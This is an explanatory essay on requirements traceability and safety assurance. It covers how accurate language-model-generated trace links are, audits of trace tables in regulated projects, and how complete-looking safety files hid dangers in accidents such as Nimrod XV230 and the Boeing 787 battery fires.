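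| Dataset | What the links connect | Possible pairs | True links | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CM1 | NASA instrument requirements and design elements | 1,166 | 45 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| EasyClinic | Descriptions of how people use a clinic system, and tests | 1,890 | 63 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| EasyClinic | The same descriptions, and diagrams of the system's interactions | 600 | 26 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
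| CCHIT | Healthcare software requirements and US health privacy rules | 10,640 | 78 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Recall was at least 80% on every dataset, but on CM1 and CCHIT roughly three in five proposed links were wrong. The researchers kept 40% of each dataset for the final test, which left only about 18 true links in CM1 and 10 in the set with diagrams. With so few links, finding one more would noticeably change the score.

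The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. Alturayeif and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between February and May 2025, and today's models would probably do better. How much better they would need to be depends mostly on how rare true links are.

### A table that is full and mostly wrong

Suppose the pump has 200 requirements and 300 design elements, and 400 of the 60,000 possible pairs are true links. A model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate finds 360 of the true links, but also wrongly links 596 of the 59,600 unrelated pairs.

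| | Truly linked | Unrelated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model proposes a link | 360 | 596 | 956 |
| The model proposes no link | 40 | 59,004 | 59,044 |
| Total | 400 | 59,600 | 60,000 |

The model has classified 98.9% of the pairs correctly, but 62% of the links in the table are wrong. Its F2 score would be 0.70, slightly above the 0.68 that Alturayeif and colleagues reached on CM1.

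The pump's numbers are invented but realistic. Dearstyne and colleagues used a dataset from a drone system with 232 true links among 45,342 pairs of design descriptions and code files, an even smaller share than in the pump's table. The model's precision and recall on CCHIT imply that it wrongly linked about 0.9% of unrelated pairs. On CM1, it wrongly linked about 5%, a rate that would put almost 3,000 wrong links into the pump's table.

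Precision falls as true links become rarer, even if the model judges each pair just as well. With the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate on CM1, where about 1 pair in 26 is a true link, 78% of the proposed links would be right. In the pump's table, where 1 pair in 150 is a true link, only 38% are right. Large projects usually have a lower share of true links, because each requirement still concerns only a few parts of the system as the number of parts grows. A model that performs well on a small test set can therefore put many wrong links in a large project's table.

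To keep wrong links below 5% of the pump's table, the model could make only about 18 of them, or one mistake in roughly 3,300 unrelated pairs.

The table would also look full. It has nearly five links per requirement on average, so a script that counted filled cells would report almost complete coverage. Suppose the team forgot to build anything for one of the 200 requirements. Its row should be empty, and that gap would be visible even in a matrix nobody had checked. But the model compares the requirement with 300 design elements and wrongly accepts about three of them. If the errors are independent, the row stays empty only 0.99³⁰⁰ of the time, or about 5%. Real errors probably cluster around items with similar wording, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a generated table is likely to hide many of the gaps that a matrix is useful for revealing.

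### What newer models can do

Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on a harder kind of tracing. They used nine projects from the development of the Rust programming language, each with a stated goal, a page tracking the work and a long developer discussion. The discussions contained 80,642 messages in total. They gave the model a goal or a tracking page, asked for the five most relevant passages from the discussion, and checked the answers by hand.

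Between 53% and 91% of the passages were relevant, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of link. GPT-5.5 did best, with 91% for links from tracking pages and 73% for links from goals when told to reason step by step. The same instruction made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse on tracking pages. Each percentage comes from a single run and is based on 45 links, in nine lists of five.

These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. A model that has to return its five best answers can leave out the doubtful ones, while a model filling in a matrix has to judge every pair. Dąbrowski and colleagues could not measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the true links. They also counted a link as valid as long as the two items concerned the same objective, technical issue or design discussion. A passage in which developers complain that R3 is impossible to meet would therefore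 count as validly linked to R3.

Wei and colleagues built RADIANT, a system in which several language-model agents generate the links along with the design. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that steers itself around obstacles. From a set of written requirements, RADIANT produces a list of the concepts involved, a modelling language for describing the vehicle, a model of the vehicle in that language, and a state machine, which sets out the vehicle's operating modes and the conditions for switching between them. At each layer, one agent records which requirement led to which element. The researchers ran the system ten times with each of three language models: DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3-max and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

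They report coverage, the accuracy of the links against an expert's version, and whether the linked element exists in the generated design at all:

| Layer | Coverage | Link accuracy (F1) | Links whose target exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | At least 98% | 0.53 to 0.72 | 100% |
| Modelling language | At least 98% | Not reported | 100% |
| Vehicle model | At least 98% | Not reported | 100% |
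| Behaviour (state machine) | 67% for two of the models | 1.00 | 73% to 100% |

The layer with higher coverage is the less trustworthy one. Almost every requirement has a link in the concept layer, but many of those links are wrong, or the right ones are missing. In the behaviour layer, the links match the expert's exactly, but a third of the requirements have none, a gap that a reviewer can see and ask about. The agent linked requirements about switching between modes and skipped those that define variables, constants and the modes themselves.

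The perfect score in the behaviour layer is less impressive than it looks. Wei and colleagues had written a separate requirement for each of the 18 switches between modes, which probably made matching them easy. And with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27% of the behaviour links named the right element, but that element was missing from the state machine the model had generated.

A program can catch that kind of error. In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) had models write a requirement's identifier beside each significant line of code, and a script then looked for identifiers that weren't in the specification. To test the script, Panda planted unrequested code, most of it labelled with made-up identifiers. The script caught 86% of these additions in code from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 88% in code from GLM-5-turbo, with no false alarms. Ordinary tests missed all of them because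 the extra code didn't break anything.

The additions that escaped detection had no identifier. The script also checks only that an identifier exists. If a model wrote "R3" beside the pump's battery code, the script would accept it, because R3 is a real requirement.

### The case for generated links

No engineer is going to read all 60,000 of the pump's pairs, but a language model could judge them cheaply. On CM1, a run over the roughly 470 pairs in the test set cost between 10 cents and $4, depending on the model. At those prices, judging all 60,000 would cost about $13 to $510 if the texts were of similar length.

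The savings can extend to the whole design. In a study by Wei and colleagues with six participants, building the vehicle's models and assessing the effect of one change took 278 to 510 minutes without RADIANT and 20 to 42 minutes with it. Assessing the change alone took 35 to 62 minutes by hand and about one minute with the tool. Six people are too few for precise figures, but the difference is large.

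Models can also find links that people forgot. Dearstyne and colleagues found 26 items in CM1 with no links, although the project expected lower-level items to fulfil every high-level requirement. They think people probably forgot to record some of the links. Researchers have used this dataset as ground truth for years. If a model proposes one of the forgotten links, the scoring counts it as a mistake, so a precision of 40% on CM1 may be somewhat too low.

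The fair comparison for a model is with two tired engineers searching for "air bubble" a month before a deadline, not with a perfect table. A model that reads both texts in full may well do better than they would, and boredom will not affect its work after the first hundred rows.

Alturayeif and colleagues recommend their method only as an aid to human analysts, who would confirm or discard each proposed link. For the pump, analysts would read 956 pairs instead of 60,000. A written explanation with each link could speed this up. Reviewers gave the explanations from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 average scores of about 4 out of 5 for correctness and use of evidence, but Dąbrowski and colleagues included only links that had already turned out to be valid. The scores therefore don't measure how convincing the explanations for wrong links are, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. In an earlier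 pilot, the researchers found that plausible-looking links often needed checking against the surrounding discussion.

The whole case depends on that review, and people may not be very good at it. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* describes an earlier experiment in which analysts did not improve the automatically generated matrices they were given, contrary to the researchers' expectations. With the same 80 hours as before, the pump's two engineers would have about five minutes for each of the 956 proposed links. They would have to reject 596 of those links, and their list would not include the 40 true links that the model missed.

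## What studies of real projects found

Researchers know more about missing trace links in real projects than about wrong ones, because missing links are easier to find. An auditor can find a missing link by comparing the trace table with a list of the links it should contain, but somebody has to read both linked items to find a wrong one.

### Ten submissions to the FDA

*Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the traceability information that manufacturers prepared for 10 submissions to the FDA. It found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety promptly.

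The yardstick was an older version of the FDA's guidance on premarket submissions. Every manufacturer had made some attempt to follow it, according to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. The main kinds are easy to picture on the infusion pump:

- A missing path means that the table has no links at all between two types of item. If the pump's developer never linked hazards to requirements, a reviewer who started from air in the line would have nowhere to go.
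- A missing link is a gap in a path that otherwise exists, such as one requirement without a test when the others have one.
- A redundant link repeats a connection that the table already makes by another route. Suppose the table links air in the line to R3, R3 to T12, and air in the line directly to T12. A developer who replaces the test then has to change two entries and may change only one.
- A link is too coarse if it points to something too big to check, such as a whole design document.

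These deficiencies made it very difficult to work out why a manufacturer had made a particular link. Other researchers saw similar problems when observing software safety certification. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Nejati said that the links from safety requirements to the design often lack the detail certifiers need for a systematic inspection. Suppliers then have to repair the links, which can be very expensive.

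The FDA audit covers only paperwork, so it doesn't show that any of the 10 products was unsafe. Ten submissions are also too few to show how common each problem was across the industry. But these manufacturers left large gaps in their tables even though they knew a regulator would read them.

The earlier calculation of how much a full matrix should change a reader's mind used an invented figure: at least 95% of developers produce one, whether their designs are good or bad. Given the audit, that figure seems too high. If full matrices are rarer, and good teams produce them much more often than bad teams do, a full matrix is stronger evidence than the calculation suggested. The audit doesn't show how much stronger, because it did not compare the matrices with the quality of the designs.

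### Seven projects and their guidelines

In 2014, Patrick Rempel and three colleagues compared seven safety-critical software projects with the guidelines that applied to them. The projects came from the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries. The guidelines included the software part of ISO 26262 and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a tool that turns a guideline into a model listing the types of item a project should have and the links it should record between them. The tool then checks the project's trace data against the model and reports missing paths, redundant or inconsistent entries, and other departures. None of the seven projects fully conformed to its guideline. Full conformity is a strict test, so this result alone doesn't show how far each project fell short.

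Teams can have a sensible reason for leaving links out. The Gene-Auto team, which built a program that turns engineering models into code, did not explicitly trace source code or tests to requirements. Andres Toom, who presented the project at the Dagstuhl seminar, explained that the team was still working out its requirements from one iteration to the next and saw little use in managing links strictly at that stage. The result was a fairly mature prototype, not a certified product. In a successor called QGen, the developers wrote the detailed requirements into the source files, beside the functions they describe, and explicitly linked the tests to requirements.

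The seven-project comparison tests only whether a project has links of the right types, so a project could pass with a complete table that contains incorrect links. This limit matters more for safety cases than the previous one. Rempel's dissertation, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), which grew out of this work, treats incorrect links and incomplete links as separate groups of problems. It also notes that people do most tracing by hand and that their mistakes often go undetected.

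### A company without the links

Outside regulated industries, a large company may have no traceability links. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a study that failed because the links were missing at the company being studied. The unnamed telecommunications company has thousands of developers and makes products such as online charging systems and mobile financial services.

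In workshops in 2019, staff complained that the effort they put into quality assurance did not match the quality they saw in use. The researchers called this "quality inflation". Some managers suspected that the team deliberately wrote "happy" test cases and put off more thorough testing. Developers said that nobody had made the quality goals explicit.

The researchers planned to identify the most troublesome requirements and then examine their tests to find where quality inflation was happening. The first step worked because the company recorded which defect reports belonged to which requirement. The second step needed links from requirements to tests, which did not exist, although everyone had assumed they did.

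The researchers tried to reconstruct the links between defect reports and tests through commits, which are recorded changes to the code. A defect report should lead to the commit that fixed the defect, and that commit should lead to the relevant tests. But only about 10% of the defect reports named a commit.

The researchers then searched in the other direction, from commits to defects. The company required developers to use a template for commit messages, with a field for the defect that the commit fixed. A script searched messages from 2016 to mid-2020 and found few references to defects. The researchers read 50 random messages and found that, in most of them, automatic tools had filled in the template or developers had used it to track code clean-ups. Counting completed templates would therefore have greatly overstated the number of links.

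The managers knew about the links between requirements and defect reports because they used them, and had never thought about the other links because those fell outside their work. Links among requirements were more valuable to the people the researchers met than links from requirements to tests.

Fucci and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overstated the need for traceability, since the company delivers large, complex software on time and keeps its customers satisfied. The company seems to manage with workarounds, its organizational structure and its design decisions. Fucci and colleagues also knew of no evidence from industry for the common claim that a software project needs traceability to succeed.

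This is a fair challenge for ordinary software, but a weaker one where safety is at stake. A company that sells charging systems can learn about many faults from customers and then fix them, but the maker of an infusion pump can't wait for patients to report air in the line. Staff at the charging company also doubted that their testing reflected the quality of the product, and without traceability links the researchers could not tell them whether they were right.

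### A project where somebody read every link

*TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare figure for wrong links, from a study of fault codes in one automotive project. A car's electronics store these codes for a mechanic to read later when they detect a malfunction, such as an expected message that never arrives.

A high-level requirement in such a project might require a module to set a fault code if it does not receive message 1 for several cycles in a row. A more detailed system requirement lists all the messages whose absence should set that code. The link between the two is valid only if message 1 is on the list.

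System engineers had made 2,132 links between the project's 1,320 high-level requirements and its 48 system requirements. Two of the researchers studied the company's tracing rules, practised on 100 links and discussed the doubtful ones with the engineers. Each then judged all 2,132 links independently. They agreed on nearly all and settled the rest together.

The researchers also looked for links the engineers had left out. Simple rules narrowed the possible pairs to 1,919, a language model picked out 502 of these as probable links, and the researchers confirmed 429 by hand.

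| Links between the two levels | Number |
| --- | --- |
| In the matrix and valid | 1,913 |
| In the matrix but invalid | 219 |
| Valid but missing from the matrix | At least 429 |

About 10% of the engineers' links were wrong, and the matrix contained at most 82% of the links it should have had. High-level requirements had 1.6 links on average, so a requirement with one wrong link could easily have a correct one too. A wrong link might mean that the car never checks for a message it should, or only that an engineer picked the wrong row. Niu and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases.

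If each link in a chain of four had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 81% in the earlier example, which used 5%. Applying the 10% to other projects would require more evidence, because it comes from one company, which already spent several weeks a year checking its links by hand and had a reason to want help. Niu and colleagues do not describe the project as certified. Fault-code requirements also follow a few fixed patterns, so a reader can check them by looking for the name of a message. A link from a hazard to a design element takes more judgment, so engineers may get it wrong more often.

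The people who check links make mistakes too. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (2018) describes experiments in which analysts corrected matrices that software had produced. Analysts who received a poor matrix usually improved it a lot, but those who received a good one tended to make it worse by adding false links and removing true ones. When an analyst took unusually long over a link, the decision tended to be wrong.

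An audit of a nearly correct table could therefore report some errors that the auditors introduced. Niu's two reviewers agreed closely, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the 219 invalid links. But their agreement would not reveal a mistake that both made because they had learned the same rules.

A tool that checks links is also easy to overrate when most of the links are valid. A program that accepted every link in this project would be right 90% of the time. Niu and colleagues asked Claude 2, an old model, about each link without giving it any examples. It was right 91% of the time but caught only about 2% of the invalid links. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet six similar links with each question, three valid and three invalid, that people had already judged. It caught 93% of the invalid links, and 95% of the links it rejected were invalid. To copy this result, a company needs a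 stock of links that people have already checked.

### Whether links help developers

Trace links can make programmers faster and more accurate. In a controlled experiment by Mäder and Egyed, which Mäder summarized for Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 71 people did real programming tasks on two projects that others had developed, with trace links for only half of the tasks. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions, which would mean, for example, six correct solutions in ten instead of four.

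This is better evidence than a survey of existing projects could give, because the experimenters decided which tasks came with links. In a survey, links could be associated with better code only because careful teams both keep better traceability tables and write better code. The experiment's comparison is fair as long as neither condition had easier tasks or better programmers.

The likely explanation is that people who don't know a program spend much of their time looking for the code they need to change, and a link takes them there. Developers who wrote the program themselves would probably benefit less.

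The experiment compared having links with having none, so it can't show what happens when a table is full but some of its links are wrong. A programmer who follows a bad link may soon notice, because the code at the other end has nothing to do with the task. An assessor who sees the same link in a safety case gets no such warning without opening the document it points to. Mäder and Egyed's result is therefore a good reason for developers to keep links, but it is little help in deciding how far an assessor should trust them.

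Rempel and Mäder then looked for the same benefit in medium and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a development activity and compared this with the number of defects. They found a statistically significant relationship between traceability and the defect rate, and Mäder concludes that traceability improves software quality.

Nobody assigned the links in those projects, so the relationship could have another cause. Suppose that a careful team and a hurried team each write 50 components. The careful team links 40 of its components well and averages 2 defects in each component, linked or not. The hurried team links 10 of its components well and averages 6 defects in each, again whether it linked them or not. The 50 well-linked components then average

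(40 × 2 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 2.8 defects

and the 50 poorly linked ones average

(10 × 2 + 40 × 6) / 50 = 5.2 defects

In this example, good links appear to cut defects by almost half but actually have no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as component size, but care is hard to measure. Measures of link completeness also count wrong links the same as right ones. The experiment found a benefit that differences between teams could not easily explain, which makes it more believable that some of the effect is real.

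Old links can also be useful. Borg and colleagues built a tool for an automation company that suggests which documents a change may affect, based on links that engineers recorded when they dealt with earlier issues. The researchers replayed 12 years of the company's issue reports, and the tool's top 10 suggestions contained about 40% of the items that each issue had affected. Developers on two teams that tried the tool said in interviews that it was valuable. The tool is a helpful reminder for an engineer who would otherwise start from memory, but it would be a poor safety check because it misses more than half of the affected items.

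*Grand Challenges of Traceability* reports on 14 interviews in process automation, where companies maintain links carefully to comply with safety standards. Even there, not every engineer found the links particularly useful. The researchers recommended making the links easier to access, so that the people who do the work of maintaining them would also benefit.

### How often certified links are wrong

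Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often trace links in certified systems are wrong. The FDA audit and the seven-project comparison are both more than 10 years old, and there seems to be no newer audit of the same kind. The closest is the study by Niu and colleagues, which covered one project and one type of link.

One reason is that researchers have mostly worked on tools that create links. *SoK* (2026), a review of that work, found that researchers had applied 95% of the linking methods in an academic setting and only 5% in specific industrial projects. The usual way of scoring those tools also hides errors in the matrices that people made. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a method for linking requirements to code, acknowledges that when a tool finds a valid link that is missing from the matrix, the link counts against the tool.

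Niu's numbers show how large this effect can be. A perfect tool would propose all 2,342 valid links in the fault-code project, including the 429 that the engineers missed. Scored against the engineers' original matrix, it would have 82% precision and 90% recall, while a tool that reproduced that matrix, mistakes included, would score 100% on both.

Other gaps matter at least as much for a safety case. An invalid link is a problem in the records, and none of these studies counts how many such links concealed a fault in the product. The studies also don't follow the products into use to see whether those with poor tables had more accidents or recalls. The most useful experiment for assessors would give some of them a table with checked links and others a table with unchecked links, then compare how many planted design faults each group found.

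Measuring the error rate itself would not take an enormous effort. If about 10% of links are wrong, a random sample of 400 would give an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points either way. The links should come from many projects, because errors within one project tend to have the same causes, and that clustering would widen the margin somewhat. At an hour per link, the time that Dearstyne and colleagues reported for a knowledgeable researcher, one reviewer would need 400 hours, or 10 working weeks. A second reviewer would double that.

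Access to data is a bigger obstacle than cost. Niu and colleagues could not release their data, and Fucci and colleagues could not name the company they studied. A regulator has better access because it already receives tables from many manufacturers and, for the riskier medical devices, the design specifications that the links point to.

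## How a complete safety file can hide a danger

After a serious accident, investigators get access that researchers usually lack. They can read the safety file and the documents behind each entry, and question the people who signed them. They often find that a great deal of safety work was done before the accident, as Rae and Alexander (2017) point out in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, NASA willingly put effort into identifying safety problems but was very reluctant to believe they were real.

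### Probative blindness

Evidence is probative if it helps to prove or disprove something. For a safety activity to count as probatively blind, giving more confidence than its findings justify, Rae and Alexander set three conditions:

1. Somebody carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
2. Somebody intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety.
3. The organization's beliefs about safety did not change as a result.

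A test that nobody ran therefore doesn't count, and neither does a poster telling staff to wear helmets, because nobody expects a poster to reveal a fault. The relevant beliefs are those of the people who decide on the design or its operation, and they often see only a summary of the results. The term applies to a particular piece of work, not to a technique, so the same type of hazard analysis can be blind on one project and reveal a fatal flaw on the next.

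The third condition is a little awkward, because a good test of a safe pump also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. Rae and Alexander therefore define blindness as an inability to change beliefs. Regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger, but this is false of a blind activity. The infusion pump's test T12 is blind in this sense, because the alarm sounds whether or not the motor stops. A full but unchecked matrix is nearly blind, because good and bad designs are almost equally likely to have one.

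For their case studies, Rae and Alexander chose four accidents in which, according to existing accounts, people's beliefs about safety played a significant part: two battery failures on Boeing 787 aircraft in 2013, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and a series of deaths in an Australian home insulation program in 2009 and 2010.

They read at least one official report on each accident, along with supporting documents, and listed the safety activities. They excluded every activity with a different explanation: nobody had performed it, nobody had expected it to reveal anything, it had raised concern but led to no effective response, or it had no bearing on the accident. They counted the rest as probative blindness. They then labelled each passage about the remaining activities and grouped the labels into themes, some about how the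 activities failed and others about the conditions that made failure likely.

All four cases ended badly, so the study can't show how common blindness is in projects that never have an accident. Rae and Alexander also took the investigators' causal claims at face value. They assumed that people had acted reasonably given what they believed, because in hindsight you can't tell an honest mistake from negligence by actions alone. They present their own causal claims as cautious hypotheses. The cases are still good evidence that blindness happens, and they show in some detail how.

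### How bad news gets lost

Sometimes the analysis misses the hazard or underestimates it. An earlier study by Barton and Rae suggests that this happens in about 20% of accidents, counting only hazards the analysts could reasonably have found.

In other cases, a test reveals the problem but the team blames the test. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 people, a laboratory tested the foam cement meant to seal the well. The first three tests showed that the mixture was unstable, and each time people blamed the test. The fourth test finished only after the crew had pumped the cement into the well.

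The crew then checked the seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the cement was holding, the pressure should have stayed low, but it kept rising. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which fluid outside the pipe squeezed it, and measured the pressure in a smaller pipe instead. That pressure stayed low, so they recorded the test as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

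Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it passes "double dipping". The earlier example of a real check, which 98% of good designs and 20% of bad ones pass, can show how much this weakens the evidence. A single pass raised the reader's confidence from 70% to 92%. If the team allows itself three attempts, and the attempts are independent, a bad design passes at least once with probability

1 − 0.80³ ≈ 0.49

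Nearly every good design also passes, so the reader's confidence should rise only to about 83%. But a file that contains only the successful attempt looks the same as before.

Managers can also demand stronger proof of bad news than of good. During Columbia's last flight, engineers worried about a piece of insulating foam that had struck the wing at launch. Managers expected them to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, instead of asking for proof that it was safe. Before the previous mission, good news had needed much less proof. A report accompanying the briefing slides put the chance of losing foam from the same area at 1%, but the calculation left out several known losses and assumed that flights with no record of a loss had none. A later review estimated the chance at 10%.

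Finally, uncertainty can disappear as results move up through an organization. The engineers who analyzed the strike on Columbia were not very confident in their conclusion that the damage was acceptable, but managers took it as confirmation that they had nothing to worry about.

The Australian insulation program lost information in a similar way. At a meeting in February 2009, industry representatives told officials that installers in New Zealand had died while fitting foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops, hired consultants and completed a risk register in April. The register did not include training or workplace safety, so its readers would have known less about the danger of foil than people who had attended the February meeting. Four people died on projects under the program between October 2009 and February 2010. Two of them were electrocuted after metal staples were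 used with the foil.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, collected in a bay beside one of the tanks and ignited on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in a speech that the crew had no chance of putting the fire out because they could not reach that part of the fuselage and no automatic system covered it.

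Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the independent inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in full in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, the manufacturer's successor connected another hot-air system to the duct in about 1979, and a permanent refuelling modification followed in about 1989.

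The Nimrod's safety case, prepared from 2001 to 2005, was supposed to find dangers of this kind. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Much of the work was listing hazards and deciding what to do about each one. British military projects record this in a hazard log, which the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* describes as a "traceable record" of how a project manages its hazards. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The groups overlapped, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards were open, unclassified or both. The fire risk from the hot-air duct, hazard H73, was both.

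BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unfinished. The Ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

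In November 2004, before the work was over, the duct from the 1979 modification ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call".

The failure was in hazard records and review. Haddon-Cave's summary does not blame a requirements matrix or a wrong link between a requirement and a test. But a hazard log entry has the same weakness as a trace link, because both are short labels that stand for work recorded elsewhere. Anyone can type "Tolerable" beside H73 or "D7" beside R3, and a reader can't tell from the label whether anyone did the work.

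H73 also shows that completing a record can make it worse. While the hazard was open and unclassified, anyone reading the log could see that the matter was unsettled. The Ministry removed that warning when it rated the hazard without the analysis that should have come first. An unfinished entry, like an empty cell in a matrix, is useful only if somebody looks at it and treats it as work still to be done.

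The people involved saw little reason to look. Haddon-Cave found that, after the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, people widely assumed it was "safe anyway", and this turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Rae and Alexander make the same point about the Nimrod, although it isn't one of their four case studies. The safety case was meant from the start to supply evidence for confidence the organization already had.

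The Nimrod case only partly fits their account. BAE Systems knew it had left hazards open, so its silence about them at the handover meetings was concealment, which they deliberately excluded from their method. The Ministry's false sense of security fits their account much better.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is fairly convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because the engineers had already listed hazard H73 and only had to finish assessing it.

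He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", bringing the work in-house and making it more focused. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the qualities he wanted, such as being succinct, easy to understand and light on documents. Rae and Alexander think that renaming a common practice would cause confusion, but they agree that it matters whether people set out to find risks or to demonstrate safety.

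### The Boeing 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. In the Boston battery, a short circuit inside one of the eight lithium-ion cells caused thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, which spread to the other seven.

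Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent, or burst open and release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. Both failures involved venting, yet the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. The predicted rate comes from *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Rae and Alexander give a prediction of less than one in ten billion, a thousand times lower, but the investigators' figure is the better one to use.

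At the predicted rate, the expected number of ventings in 52,000 hours is

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

and the chance of two or more is about 0.0052² / 2, or roughly 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was almost 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to pin down the true rate, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

The prediction relied heavily on one test. In November 2006, the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The other cells did not overheat, and the company concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread or start a fire. This conclusion influenced the risk calculations and the design of the battery's enclosure.

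GS Yuasa documented only one such test. Even if a short circuit spread to other cells nine times out of ten, a single test would have a one-in-ten chance of showing no spread. To be 95% confident that it spreads in fewer than one case in ten, the company would have needed 29 tests in a row without spread, because 0.90²⁹ is just under 0.05.

The test was also too mild, because GS Yuasa did not run it at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C). It used a development unit instead of the final design, in a setup that did not fully represent the installation on the aircraft. Repeating the test 29 times under those conditions would have given a precise result, but not for the final battery as installed on the aircraft.

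GS Yuasa was also confident because more than 14,000 cells of similar design were in service and none had gone into thermal runaway. This was reasonable evidence that cells seldom fail, at least in those uses, but it was no evidence of whether a failure would spread, because there had been no failure to observe.

The factory inspections were even less informative. GS Yuasa used a CT scanner to look inside every finished battery for debris and for wrinkles in the cells' windings, either of which could lead to a short circuit. It rejected fewer than 1% of the batteries. After the fires, investigators found that the scanners' resolution settings were too coarse to show debris or wrinkles. They also found numerous defects when they took apart batteries from aircraft in service.

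A company would hope for a low rejection rate from a well-run factory, but a scanner that can't detect the defects also produces one. The factory's records would list both a clean battery and one full of debris as having passed.

Several organizations could have caught these mistakes. Thales, which designed the part of the electrical system that contained the batteries, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis in its safety assessment, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed. Rae and Alexander describe the result as an inverted pyramid built on inadequate tests.

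Three reviews sound like strong protection. If each one missed 30% of serious errors, and they did so independently, all three would miss only

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 ≈ 0.03

or 3%. But these reviews were far from independent, because each organization started from the previous one's conclusion that the battery was safe. The analysis also did not identify the assumption that thermal runaway would stay within one cell, and reviewers are unlikely to question an assumption that isn't on the page. A fourth reviewer with the same documents would probably have added very little.

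Better tracing might have helped here. The FAA had set nine special conditions for using lithium-ion batteries on the 787, including one on thermal runaway. It approved Boeing's certification plan even though the plan lacked enough detail to show how Boeing would demonstrate compliance with each condition. Rae and Alexander quote the NTSB's conclusion that the FAA therefore could not effectively use "traceability principles" to judge whether the plan was complete.

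A table with a row for each condition would have required Boeing to name its evidence on thermal runaway. The obvious entry would have been the nail test, which would have made the row look complete. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to open the test report and notice the temperature, the setup and the use of a development unit.

The table could also have omitted the most important requirement, because a table that starts from the requirements has no row for one that nobody wrote. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB attributed the fire partly to Boeing's failure to include design requirements that would limit the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell. After the fires, Boeing put the battery in a stainless steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft.

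### Whether safety cases make the problem worse

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a pump is safe will naturally look for reasons to think it is. According to slides hosted by CPS-VO, a website for engineering researchers, people can always find some argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not.

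Suppose a safe pump passes 19 of 20 tests and a dangerous one passes 14. An engineer who needs ten passed tests for a safety case can find them for either pump, and the two safety cases will look equally strong. The engineer can do this without lying or even noticing that they are selecting tests, because a failed test can always seem less relevant than a passed one.

Reviewers have the same bias, according to Leveson's summary of the argument in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. A reviewer who follows a well-organized argument from claim to evidence is thinking about why the system is safe and may never ask what the argument leaves out. Leveson also thinks regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge every argument individually. The alternative in the thread is prescriptive regulation, which uses past experience to set the precautions a developer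 must take.

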